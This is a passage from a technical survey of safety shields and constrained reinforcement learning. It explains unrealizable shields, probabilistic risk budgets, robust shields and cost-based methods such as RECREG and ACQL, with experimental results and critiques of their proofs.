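Conflicts are harder to find when the rules involve numbers. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, report that shields for such settings are often unrealizable. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent responds with a whole number y. There are two rules:

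- If x is less than 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x is 2 or more, y must be less than x at the same step.

The agent can obey either rule alone. But if the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the agent's second number must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which no whole number is. If the agent could choose fractions, 1.5 would satisfy both rules.

Rodríguez and colleagues use a solver to search for such traps automatically. For a chosen number of steps k, the solver looks for environment choices x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ such that every possible series of responses y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ breaks a rule. In the example, it finds nothing for k = 1 and the trap "1, 2" for k = 2. A trap proves that no shield exists, and the engineer can use it to see why. Finding none does not prove that a shield exists, because there might be a longer trap, or the environment might be able to force a violation only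 by reacting to the agent's responses. A second version of the search covers environments that react, also up to a chosen number of steps.

An engineer who finds a trap can relax the rules, redesign the system, or sometimes just make a justified assumption about the environment. Brorholt and colleagues consider a line of cars in which each car has to keep a safe distance from the one in front. No shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move, and it might then collide with the car in front. A shield does exist if it can assume that the car behind will not hit the car it protects. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the argument is not circular. The cars do not have to communicate, and computing a small shield for each one took seconds instead of hours.

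Some shields don't guarantee that a safe action will always be available. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) has no model of the games, so its shield runs the game's emulator ahead of the agent to look for an action that can lead to H safe steps. If there is none, the shield allows whatever action the policy chooses.

With a horizon of 5, the shield prevented violations of rules that depend on recent actions, such as not overheating a gun by firing too often. It did much less for the other rules. For an agent trained with DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, 26 of the 43 rules were broken in every run, with or without the shield. In the bowling game, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, too early for the shield to foresee the miss. Similarly, if the washing robot's passage took ten steps to cross, a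 shield with a horizon of 5 would let the contaminated robot in and detect the danger only when there was no way out. Looking much further ahead can take far more computation, because the number of paths can grow exponentially. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million paths of 5 steps and 3.6 trillion of 10. The shield usually avoids most of this work by checking the policy's preferred path first.

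### Shields for continuous movement

A robot that can move any distance in any direction has infinitely many states and actions, so a shield cannot list them in a table. For a robot that navigates without a map, Kim and colleagues instead write the shield's rules as inequalities. One rule limits how far the robot may drive towards an obstacle that its lidar detects. Another forbids it from repeating roughly the same action in roughly the same position while the earlier attempt is still in the shield's memory.

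Before deployment, a program checks whether the rules are realizable, meaning that for every combination of sensor readings and shield memory, at least one movement satisfies every rule. During a run, whenever the policy proposes an unsafe movement, a solver finds one that satisfies the rules. Checking one movement at a time is enough here because, in the model, the robot turns, drives a short distance and carries no momentum into the next step. For a robot that needs several steps to brake, the rules would have to include the stopping distance.

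Testing is a poor substitute for this check. In one configuration, the shield stored the last 100 steps and never ran out of safe movements in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that it could. With the same memory but a coarser division of the robot's movements, it ran out in 336 of 500 episodes. A robot in a tight spot uses up one group of similar movements with each attempt, so a long memory and a coarse division soon leave it with no movements to try.

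Kim and colleagues then tested a realizable configuration on five policies, with 500 runs per policy. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its target, followed by the share that ended in a collision, for three of the policies:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and repetition rules | Same rules, closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
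| Partly trained | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Fully trained, lidar data withheld | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

The collision rules worked as intended, but many of the blind policy's crashes turned into runs where the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. The repetition rule, which needs memory, helped the robot escape this pattern. In the last column, the shield also chose the safe movement closest to the one the policy had selected, which helped the blind policy most. For the trained policies, the improvements are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

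The remaining collisions, in 1 per cent of runs, were with obstacles that the lidar's 23 beams missed. The proof covers every possible set of readings, but not obstacles that don't appear in them. In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross a space without getting too close to each other, and each could observe everything relevant. The shield reduced violations from 35–49 per cent to zero, but the agents' policies had not learned to avoid each other, so the improvement looks larger than it would with ordinary training.

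Penalties in training did not achieve the same result. Kim and colleagues also trained policies with a limit on expected collisions, and even the best from 50 training runs collided in 5 to 9 per cent of tests. However, the shield does not yet find replacement movements fast enough for real-time use, and the realizability check can reject a good shield because of situations that the robot would never reach.

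### Learning the model during training

All these shields require a model or an emulator in advance, though part of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it needs neither. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds the model during training. The method records the agent's runs as a tree and merges branches that behave alike, which produces a finite model of the environment. It then solves the safety game on this model and repeats the process as new runs arrive.

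The program knows the rule from the start and only has to learn the environment. This helps with the washing robot. If a clean robot goes through the passage, the program can safely learn that the passage leads to the laboratory. Once the program has merged the clean and contaminated robots' experiences of the corridor, the shield can block the passage for a contaminated robot that has never tried it.

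If the program merges branches too early, it may treat different places as the same because they look alike. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two branches only when they share a long enough sequence of matching behaviour. The shield allows actions that the agent has never tried, because blocking them would stop the agent from learning.

That choice removes the guarantee during training. If the first robot to try the passage is contaminated, the shield lets it through. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model covers everything the real environment can do. However, the model may reach that coverage only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action that the shield allows. The proof also assumes that the agent's action and an observable action of the environment fully determine the result of each step.

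The shield reduced unsafe training episodes in all seven test environments, but by very different amounts. In a car-racing game the reduction was about 77 per cent compared with ordinary training. On a grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of unsafe episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, or about 20 per cent. The finished policies were usually at least as safe as those from ordinary training, but on the grid the share of safe test episodes fell from 80 to 73 per cent, perhaps because the shield had also blocked useful exploration. Shielding lengthened training runs by up to two and a half hours.

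*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It assumes that engineers know enough about the environment to supply an initial shield, which may be very restrictive. As training data arrive, the program proposes a larger set of safe states, but it replaces the current shield only if the proposal passes a separate certification test. The agent therefore never depends on an untested shield, though the resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

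## Shields for uncertain or unknown environments

A shield built from the safety game guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, but this guarantee is often impossible to achieve. Suppose that when the washing robot leaves the corridor for the sink or the waste bay, it takes a wrong turn once in 1,000 trips and ends up in the laboratory. A contaminated robot in the corridor then has no move that is certain to avoid the laboratory, however rare wrong turns are. The shield therefore has to keep the robot out of the waste bay, and the robot loses one of its two jobs. If every trip from the corridor could also end in the waste bay by mistake, no shield would exist.

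The alternative is to accept a small probability of a violation. Limiting the risk of each action separately is simple but misleading, because small risks add up over a run. A 1 per cent risk at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right risk limit for one action can depend on earlier actions. In its example, an agent meets three hazards in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of a violation. It can avoid either of the first two but not the last. If the total risk may not exceed 20 per cent, the agent can face one avoidable hazard (19 per cent in total) but not both (27.1 per cent). At the second hazard, the shield therefore needs a record of whether the agent avoided the first.

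### A risk budget for the whole run

A risk budget ε limits the probability that a run ever breaks the rule. The simplest way to enforce it is to give each step t a share εₜ, with shares that add up to at most ε. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent.

Dividing a budget of 5 per cent equally over 100 steps gives each step 0.05 per cent. For a run with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest the shares 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which add up to exactly ε. These shares shrink quickly, from 61 per cent of the budget at the first step to 0.006 per cent of it at the hundredth.

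RECREG, their shielding method, enforces the budget with two policies. The task policy learns to collect reward. The backup policy learns only to avoid violations, by minimising a cost that it incurs on reaching a violated state. Ordinary discounting would make late violations seem cheap, so RECREG applies no discount before the violation. Both policies read product states. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
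2. The shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run.
3. If this risk is below the step's share, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses one.

For the washing robot, the best backup policy sends a contaminated robot to the sink and keeps a clean one away from the waste bay. The laboratory door still sticks one time in ten, so a contaminated robot that tries it gets in, and breaks the rule, about 90 per cent of the time. The risks in the corridor are then:

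| Robot | Waste bay | Sink | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Contaminated | 0.2% | 0.1% | 90% |

The 0.2 per cent comes from two possible wrong turns, one on the way to the waste bay and one on the later trip to the sink.

### Why the limit holds for any task policy

Goodall and Belardinelli prove in their main theorem that the shielded agent breaks the rule with probability at most ε. They assume that the backup policy alone would break it with probability below ε from every starting state, that the shares add up to at most ε, and that the shield computes the risks correctly.

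The proof starts from the last step at which the shield accepts an action from the task policy. The backup policy takes over after that step, and the risk of taking the action and then following the backup policy is below the step's share. Each action that the shield accepted earlier adds at most its own share. If the shield never accepts an action, the backup policy controls the whole run, and its risk is below ε by assumption. The proof doesn't depend on how the task policy chooses actions, so it also covers an untrained policy or one that is trying to cause violations.

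However, the proof leaves out the risk from backup actions taken before the shield first accepts an action from the task policy. For example, suppose a two-step run has a risk budget of 5 per cent, split into equal shares of 2.5 per cent. At the first step, every action has a 4 per cent risk, so the shield rejects the task policy's action, and the backup policy's action carries the same risk. At the second step, the shield accepts an action from the task policy with a 2.4 per cent risk, although the backup policy had a risk-free one. All the assumptions hold, but the total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.976, or 6.3 per cent. The argument supports only a weaker limit, equal to the backup policy's own risk from the start plus the sum of the shares. Keeping this limit within ε would restore the guarantee.

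### Spending the budget less cautiously

Equal shares leave most of the risk budget unused. With shares of 0.05 per cent, the shield blocks every trip by a clean robot to the waste bay, because each trip carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. But doing both jobs takes about six steps, so a 100-step episode allows only about 16 such trips, with a total risk of about 1.6 per cent.

Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running balance. At each step, they subtract only the probability of a violation at that step, then adjust the balance to reflect that no violation has occurred. Subtracting the full risk of every action would count the same danger several times. It would deduct 0.1 per cent when the robot left for the waste bay, again when it returned to the corridor and again when it set off for the sink, although only the last of these moves can contaminate the laboratory.

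The theorem does not cover this scheme, which can let the total risk exceed the balance. Suppose the balance is 5 per cent and an action leads, with equal probability, to a state with an unavoidable 8 per cent risk or to one with none. The average is 4 per cent, so the shield accepts the action. Nothing can go wrong during this step, so the balance stays at 5 per cent. If the agent reaches the second state, the task policy can use almost all of that balance there. The total risk is then about (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 per cent.

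ProbShield (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead divides the budget among the possible next states. In this example, it could reserve 8 per cent for the dangerous state and 2 per cent for the harmless one, for an average of 5 per cent. Training is harder because the policy has to choose how to divide the budget as well as which action to take.

### Known, estimated and unmodelled dynamics

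RECREG has three modes, which obtain the risk of an action in different ways:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from the agent's experience | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A risk table learned directly | In the limit of unlimited experience |

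In the exact mode, a program computes the safest backup policy and all the risks before training starts, even if the reward is still unknown.

In the model-based mode, the program counts how often each action led to each next state and calculates risk from the resulting frequencies. To allow for errors in these estimates, the shield accepts an action only if its estimated risk is below the share by a margin ε′. The guarantee requires a number of visits to each state-action pair proportional to (H/ε′)²|S|, apart from a logarithmic factor, where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps the calculation looks ahead. For one of the paper's grid worlds, with 225 states, H = 9 and ε′ = 0.0005, this expression is about 73 billion. This is a worst-case figure, but an ordinary training run would provide far fewer visits.

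The model-free mode skips the transition probabilities. Let Fₖ(s, a) be the probability of a violation within k steps if the agent takes action a in product state s and then follows the backup policy. It is the average, over the possible next states s′, of

1 if s′ violates the rule, and Fₖ₋₁(s′, backup action) otherwise

with F₀ = 0. After each real step, the program moves its estimate towards this value. The estimates become correct only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so this mode can't guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

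A shield that looks only H steps ahead must also assume that if an action's risk over the whole run reaches the step's share, its risk within H steps does too. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer brake in time, because the crash follows soon, but less so for hazards whose risk builds up slowly. If an action leads to a 0.01 per cent risk at every later step, the total risk is only 0.1 per cent over 10 steps but 9.5 per cent over 1,000. With a share of 1 per cent, the shield would need to look 101 steps ahead to reject the action. Engineers can increase H without weakening the guarantee, but this requires more computation.

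Whenever the shield rejects an action, the learning algorithm sets that action's value to zero. A contaminated robot therefore gets no credit for choosing the laboratory and learns to prefer an action that the shield accepts. An earlier method, Recovery RL, instead credits the rejected action with the results of its replacement, so the task policy might never learn to stop proposing the rejected action.

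This works only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence proof assumes. In Media Streaming, one of the paper's test environments, the agent receives only penalties. The zero value given to rejected actions is then the highest possible, so the task policy would learn to favour those actions unless the experimenters shifted the rewards. The backup policy would still keep the agent safe, but the task policy would learn little.

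### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield in four environments, giving both methods the true transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safe episodes | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safe episodes | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
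| Colour grid | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man game | 99% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 99.3% | 0.97 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each method fell slightly below the required safety rate once, by no more than one standard error. Chance could explain both shortfalls, but the test was too small to rule out a real excess of violations.

Only the colour grid has a rule that depends on history. After entering a square marked B, the agent must reach a square marked M and stay there for two steps, all within 10 steps of entering B. The automaton for this rule has 22 states. In the other environments, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, stay out of lava or avoid a ghost.

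In nine tests, RECREG's other modes had to learn the risks. They were far safer than ordinary Q-learning without a shield, which had no safe episodes in five of the tests, but they performed poorly in the Pac-Man game, which has 8,124 states. The model-free mode kept only 89.4 per cent of episodes safe there, against a target of 99 per cent. The model-based mode kept 98.4 per cent safe but earned a reward of only 0.06, when collecting the food is worth 1. In the 225-state colour grid, the model-free mode kept 97.8 to 98.0 per cent of episodes safe under three rules. This meets the target of 97.5 per cent in the paper's appendix but not the 99 per cent listed with the results.

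### Seaquest and deep networks

An agent that plays a video game from screen images encounters too many states to list in a table. For such cases, RECREG builds on approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023. Both methods simulate the consequences of an action before the agent takes it, using a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded play to predict what will happen next.

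The deep version of RECREG uses the world model DreamerV3. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps. Each starts with the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If more than 1 per cent of these futures contain a predicted violation, the backup policy takes over. The automaton marks violations in the training data, but the policies do not receive its state, so the world model's memory must learn to track it.

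The main test was the submarine game Seaquest, with two separate sets of rules. Under the surfacing rules, whose automaton has 5 states, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board (its first time at the surface is exempt), and it must never run out of oxygen or be hit by an enemy. The deadline rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 31 states in the paper's main text and 32 in the appendix; 32 matches the count of k + 2 for a deadline of k steps.

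| Method | Surfacing rules: reward | Violations per 10,000 steps | Deadline rule: reward | Violations per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG reduced violations of the deadline rule by 86 per cent without losing reward. It made little difference to violations of the surfacing rules, probably because an agent that plays well already follows most of them. There is no clear evidence that RECREG improves on AMBS. Its violation rates were slightly higher than AMBS's, and with five training runs per method, the differences in reward could be due to chance.

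Shielding had greater drawbacks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks with simple invariants. In the hardest of the three tasks, RECREG cut the violation rate from 19 to 2 per cent of steps, but the reward fell from 20.6 to 7.9. Running the simulations also cut training speed by about half.

None of the formal guarantees fully applies here. The limit on violations requires correct risk calculations, and nobody can verify that a world model predicts every relevant state accurately. The convergence proofs cover tabular methods, not neural networks. The Seaquest runs also set no risk budget for a whole episode. They allowed a 1 per cent risk at every step of episodes that could last 27,000 steps. These per-step risks add up to 270, but a limit on a probability is useful only if it is below 1. Dividing a 1 per cent budget equally would allow each step a risk of 0.00004 per cent, which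 512 simulations cannot measure because a single bad outcome counts as 0.2 per cent.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues call these properties strong safety and strong permissiveness, and prove that when the permitted probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield has both.

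Suppose each run starts on one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut that always breaks the rule and a detour that never does. The limit is 50 per cent.

| Policy | Ground floor | First floor | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shortcut | Detour | 50% |
| B | Detour | Shortcut | 50% |
| C | Shortcut | Shortcut | 100% |

A strongly permissive shield must not interfere with A or B, so it has to allow the shortcut on both floors, which means it also allows C. A and C behave identically on the ground floor and differ only in what they would have done on the other floor, which the shield cannot observe. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because a shortcut on one floor is then unacceptable whatever the policy does on the other.

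No shield can be both safe and permissive in general, so Heck and colleagues define a weaker version of each property. Under weak safety, the behaviour the shield has allowed in this run must be consistent with at least one safe policy. Under weak permissiveness, the shield may intervene only if the policy's behaviour so far is consistent with at least one unsafe policy.

The paper then constructs two shields. The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. It adds up how much riskier each choice was than the safest one available, weighting each difference by the probability of reaching that choice. In the example, a shortcut counts as 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on either floor, which is within the limit, so the shield lets policy C break the rule every time. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive. It treats everything it has not observed as the worst case,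 so it blocks both shortcuts.

The δ-shield, an older and common design, compares each action's risk with that of the safest action and blocks the action if the difference or ratio is too large. Heck and colleagues show that this design can lack even the weak properties. The ratio version also fails when the safest action has no risk, because it then blocks every action that has any.

Shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is strongly safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the shortcut only on the ground floor and another only on the first floor. Saturated shields always exist, but someone has to choose between them, and there is no general algorithm for computing one.

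Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield from an agent's recorded behaviour. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then considers each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, and allows the choice if every policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the risk limit. The order in which it considers the choices matters because allowing a useless risk early can rule out a useful one later.

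The program can also do this while the agent is operating, but only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run, it could allow the shortcut on whichever floor the robot started, and the shield would again fail to block policy C.

The experiments covered all 36 combinations of four environments, three agents and three limits. A δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of them, while the shields built from recorded behaviour never exceeded it, apart from rounding. In one drone-delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, a classical shield allowed 21 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's proposed actions, while the shield built from records allowed 66 per cent. The records made no difference for an agent that acted at random in the same environment, presumably because such an agent rarely repeats a long history. A version that ignored history did better for the random agent but much worse for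 most of the reward-seeking agents. All of these shields require the true transition probabilities.

### Shields for a range of probabilities

An interval HMM lets a monitor work with ranges of probabilities when exact values are unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does the same for shields with a robust MDP, which gives a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. The shield must keep the risk within the budget even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities from these sets at every step.

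Before training, a program computes the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from each product state against this adversary. During a run, the shield stores the automaton's state and the remaining budget. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest achievable risk from that state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no more than the current budget.

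A violated state always requires a budget of 1, and the average budget can never rise above its starting value. If the budget starts at 5 per cent, for example, the probability of the agent reaching a violated state is at most 5 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe and that, under some technical conditions, the shield allows every policy that is safe for the whole range of probabilities. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their agent has to give the shield more information. In the two-floor example, policy A would assign a budget of 100 per cent to the ground floor and zero to the first floor before the run, and policy B would do the reverse. Both average 50 per cent, so the shield can accept either. Policy C needs 100 per cent on both floors, so the shield rejects it.

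The ranges can come from data. For each transition, the program computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability. The table shows how many trips to the waste bay the washing robot could make with a budget of 5 per cent, using 95 per cent intervals for the chance of a wrong turn on the way to the sink:

| Information about wrong turns | Worst case | Trips allowed |
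|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of 0.1% | 0.10% | 51 |
| 20 in 20,000 observed trips | 0.15% | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 observed trips | 0.56% | 9 |

In practice, the intervals have to be wider, because the guarantee requires all of them to contain the true values at once. Data alone also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the engineer must either know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

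Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in two versions each of Media Streaming, a colour grid and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level. When a shield did exist, the agents met that level. They earned less reward than agents with exact probabilities, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples grew. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the required safety level with small and medium samples. Small samples can also miss rare events, as with ProbGuard's Markov chain.

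The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because the experiments were small. Each evaluation used 15 episodes for each of three training runs, and even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 6.4 per cent. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions, which the experiments took from a simulator. If the simulator differs from the real environment, more samples will only narrow the ranges around the wrong values.

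## Training a policy with the monitor's memory

A shield can keep an agent safe even if its policy has learned nothing about the rule, but a policy that has learned the rule gets more done. To help the policy learn it, designers can add the monitor's memory state to the policy's input, and the training algorithm can treat the monitor's verdicts as a cost.

### What the policy gains from one bit

Suppose the washing robot starts each episode in the waste bay and has to deliver a package to the laboratory, whose door no longer sticks. If its policy depends only on the current room, then every time the robot is in the corridor, it goes to the laboratory with the same probability p and to the sink otherwise. It is contaminated on its first visit to the corridor, so it breaks the rule with probability p. If p = 0, it never delivers the package. Setting p = 0.01 cuts the risk to 1 per cent, but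 the robot then makes 99 trips to the sink on average.

A policy that takes product states as input needs only one trip. It goes to the sink from (corridor, contaminated) and to the laboratory from (corridor, clean), and delivers the package at step 4 with no risk.

The memory also matters for the critic, a network that many RL algorithms train to estimate future reward or cost. Like a single-state monitor, a critic whose only input is "corridor" gives clean and contaminated robots the same estimate.

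A rule with a time limit in seconds also needs a clock. For STL rules, Bozkurt and colleagues give the policy the automaton's current memory state, or states if there are several, and a clock reading for each. The usual alternative is to give the policy its recent history, which means 600 past states for a 60-second deadline sampled ten times a second.

### Violations as a cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to the ordinary model. The aim is to maximise

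E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs and d is a limit that the designer chooses. An automaton can supply the cost, for example 1 on entering "violated" and 0 otherwise. On product states, this cost depends only on the current step, so standard algorithms can handle a rule about history.

Many of these algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the average cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise. A simpler method fixes the penalty in advance, which amounts to setting a price for violations. Suppose an action earns 10 points and has a 10 per cent chance of a violation, with a penalty of 50 points. On average it earns

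10 − 0.1 × 50 = +5

If the only alternative is to wait and earn nothing, a well-trained policy takes the risk every time and commits about ten violations in 100 attempts. Waiting is better only if the penalty exceeds 100 points. If the chance of a violation were 1 per cent instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent but a safe alternative earned 8 points, a penalty above 20 would be enough to make that alternative better. The right penalty therefore depends on probabilities and alternatives that the designer may not know before training.

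Adjusting λ during training avoids this guesswork, but the limit still applies only to the average over runs. Rewarding a policy for its average robustness value has a similar weakness. A policy that scores +10 in 40 per cent of runs and −1 in the rest averages 3.4, while one that scores +1 in every run averages 1, so training on the average would favour the policy that breaks the rule in most runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the rule instead.

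The cost signal also arrives late. If a vehicle has 1,000 steps to surface, the cost of staying down too long appears only after the deadline passes, and the algorithm has to determine which earlier decisions caused it.

### Charging for danger before the violation

An early attempt to solve the timing problem came from Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They give the automaton's state to the policy and also use it to spread the cost over time. For each memory state q, their program estimates T(q), the average number of steps until the next violation, and computes

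Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T₀)

where T₀ is a baseline number of steps. Φ is close to 1 when a violation is near and close to 0 when it is far away. Moving from q to q′ then adds an extra cost of β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)), where β sets its size.

For the washing robot, suppose that T₀ = 10 and that a violation is on average 20 steps away when the robot is clean and 5 steps away when it is contaminated. Then Φ is 0.25 for "clean" and 0.71 for "contaminated". With β = γ = 1, entering the waste bay lowers a clean robot's reward by 0.46, and washing raises it by the same amount. The robot learns at the sink that washing was useful, without having to contaminate the laboratory first. If the run ends with the robot clean, the penalties and bonuses cancel.

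The experiments in Safety Gym compared agents with and without the automaton's state in their input, and both versions adjusted λ automatically. Adding the state lowered the total cost over training in 11 of 12 tasks and raised the final reward in seven. However, the rule was an invariant, not to touch hazards, and the automaton's state recorded how close the nearest hazard was, so these results do not show whether remembering the past helps. In three tasks with a simulated car, neither version earned more than about 3 per cent of the reward of an unconstrained agent.

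The Atari tests included rules about history, such as a ban on moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Breakout, violations of this rule fell from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, with no loss of score. In Seaquest, they fell from 9.7 to 2.7. The comparison agent had neither a penalty nor the automaton's state, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the reduction.

In tests with a simulated running robot from the MuJoCo suite, the size of the penalty greatly affected both violations and reward. The rule forbade the robot's joints from repeatedly switching direction. With a moderate penalty, violations fell from 83 to 62 per episode and the reward rose from 1,555 to 2,524, perhaps because the rule discouraged wasted movement. The largest penalty cut violations to 17, but the reward fell to 639.

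### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

A more recent method, *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), changes what the critic has to predict. It translates a rule into an automaton and, for each memory state, extracts a condition that must stay true and the goals that the agent has to reach next. For the washing robot in the "contaminated" state, the condition is "stay out of the laboratory".

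ACQL computes a robustness value, the margin by which the agent satisfies the current condition. A safety critic then estimates the smallest margin over the rest of the run. The policy chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimate is above zero.

Predicting the smallest margin is easier than predicting a total penalty. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step inside a forbidden region. The total could be 3 or 300, depending on how long the agent stays, and the critic has to learn to predict which. The smallest margin is negative in either case, and its sign is enough for the policy.

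ACQL also learns from failed attempts. If the agent misses its goal, the program relabels the run as if the goal had been the place where the agent ended up. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, gives the agent useful feedback long before it can complete the whole task.

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two earlier methods on three simulated robots: a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step. The other method assigns rewards with an automaton called a reward machine and ends the run when the agent breaks the rule. The table gives the range of success rates across the three robots.

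| Task | ACQL | LOF | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks with goals but no safety rule | 84–100% | 76–100% | 0–61% |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Keep visiting two goals and always avoid a region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

LOF did well only on tasks without safety rules, and even a penalty of 1,000 points per step did not teach it to avoid the region reliably. The third row has the only safety rule that depends on history, because the agent may enter the region only after reaching the first goal. The 60 per cent in that row comes from the moving point. The spread across its five training runs matches what three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed would give, so an engineer might have to train the policy several times.

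Replacing the smallest margin with a total cost cut the success rate on tasks with safety rules from 75 to 5 per cent. Removing hindsight experience replay cut the success rate across all tasks except the loop from 92 to 13 per cent. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a robot arm around a cabinet, and it succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then used it on a real arm but give no success rate for those runs.

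They claim that the final policy will never incur a cost if avoiding all costs is possible. This holds when actions have predictable outcomes, but it may not otherwise, because ACQL constrains only the average of the smallest margin. For example, if an action leads to a smallest margin of +1 in 90 per cent of runs and −1 in 10 per cent, the average is 0.8 and ACQL would allow it. During training, the safety critic already rules out some unsafe actions, but ACQL can't guarantee safety because the critic is still learning and the agent sometimes explores with random actions.

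### When nobody can write the rule

Some hazards are easier to recognise than to define. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, and whether this is acceptable depends on its speed, the weather and the other traffic. An engineer might struggle to write a rule for this but could watch a recording and label the drive safe or unsafe. However, one label for the whole drive does not show which steps made it unsafe.

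Low and Kumar train a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the run at every step, to divide up the blame. The network gives each step a probability of being safe, and the product of these probabilities is its estimate that the whole run is safe. Training adjusts the network until the products match the labels. For the washing robot, it might learn these values:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole run |
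|---|---|---|---|---|
| S C L (safe) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| W C L (unsafe) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To tell the two runs apart at step 3, the summary must contain the same information as the automaton's one bit. The negative logarithm of each probability is then the cost of that step. The cost of entering the laboratory is 3.0 in the unsafe run and 0.02 in the safe one. The policy takes the summary and the current state as input.

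Low and Kumar tested this method on nine control tasks. In one, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In another, a vehicle could spend at most 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A script labelled about 400,000 runs per task, and the network classified 97 to 99 per cent of runs correctly. The policies learned to obey the rules, with a target of 90 per cent safe runs.

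Policies that could not read the summary did worse in three tasks but still performed reasonably well in most. They probably managed without it because a robot's current speed is a good clue to its recent average speed. The washing robot's corridor provides no such clue, so hiding the summary would do more harm there.

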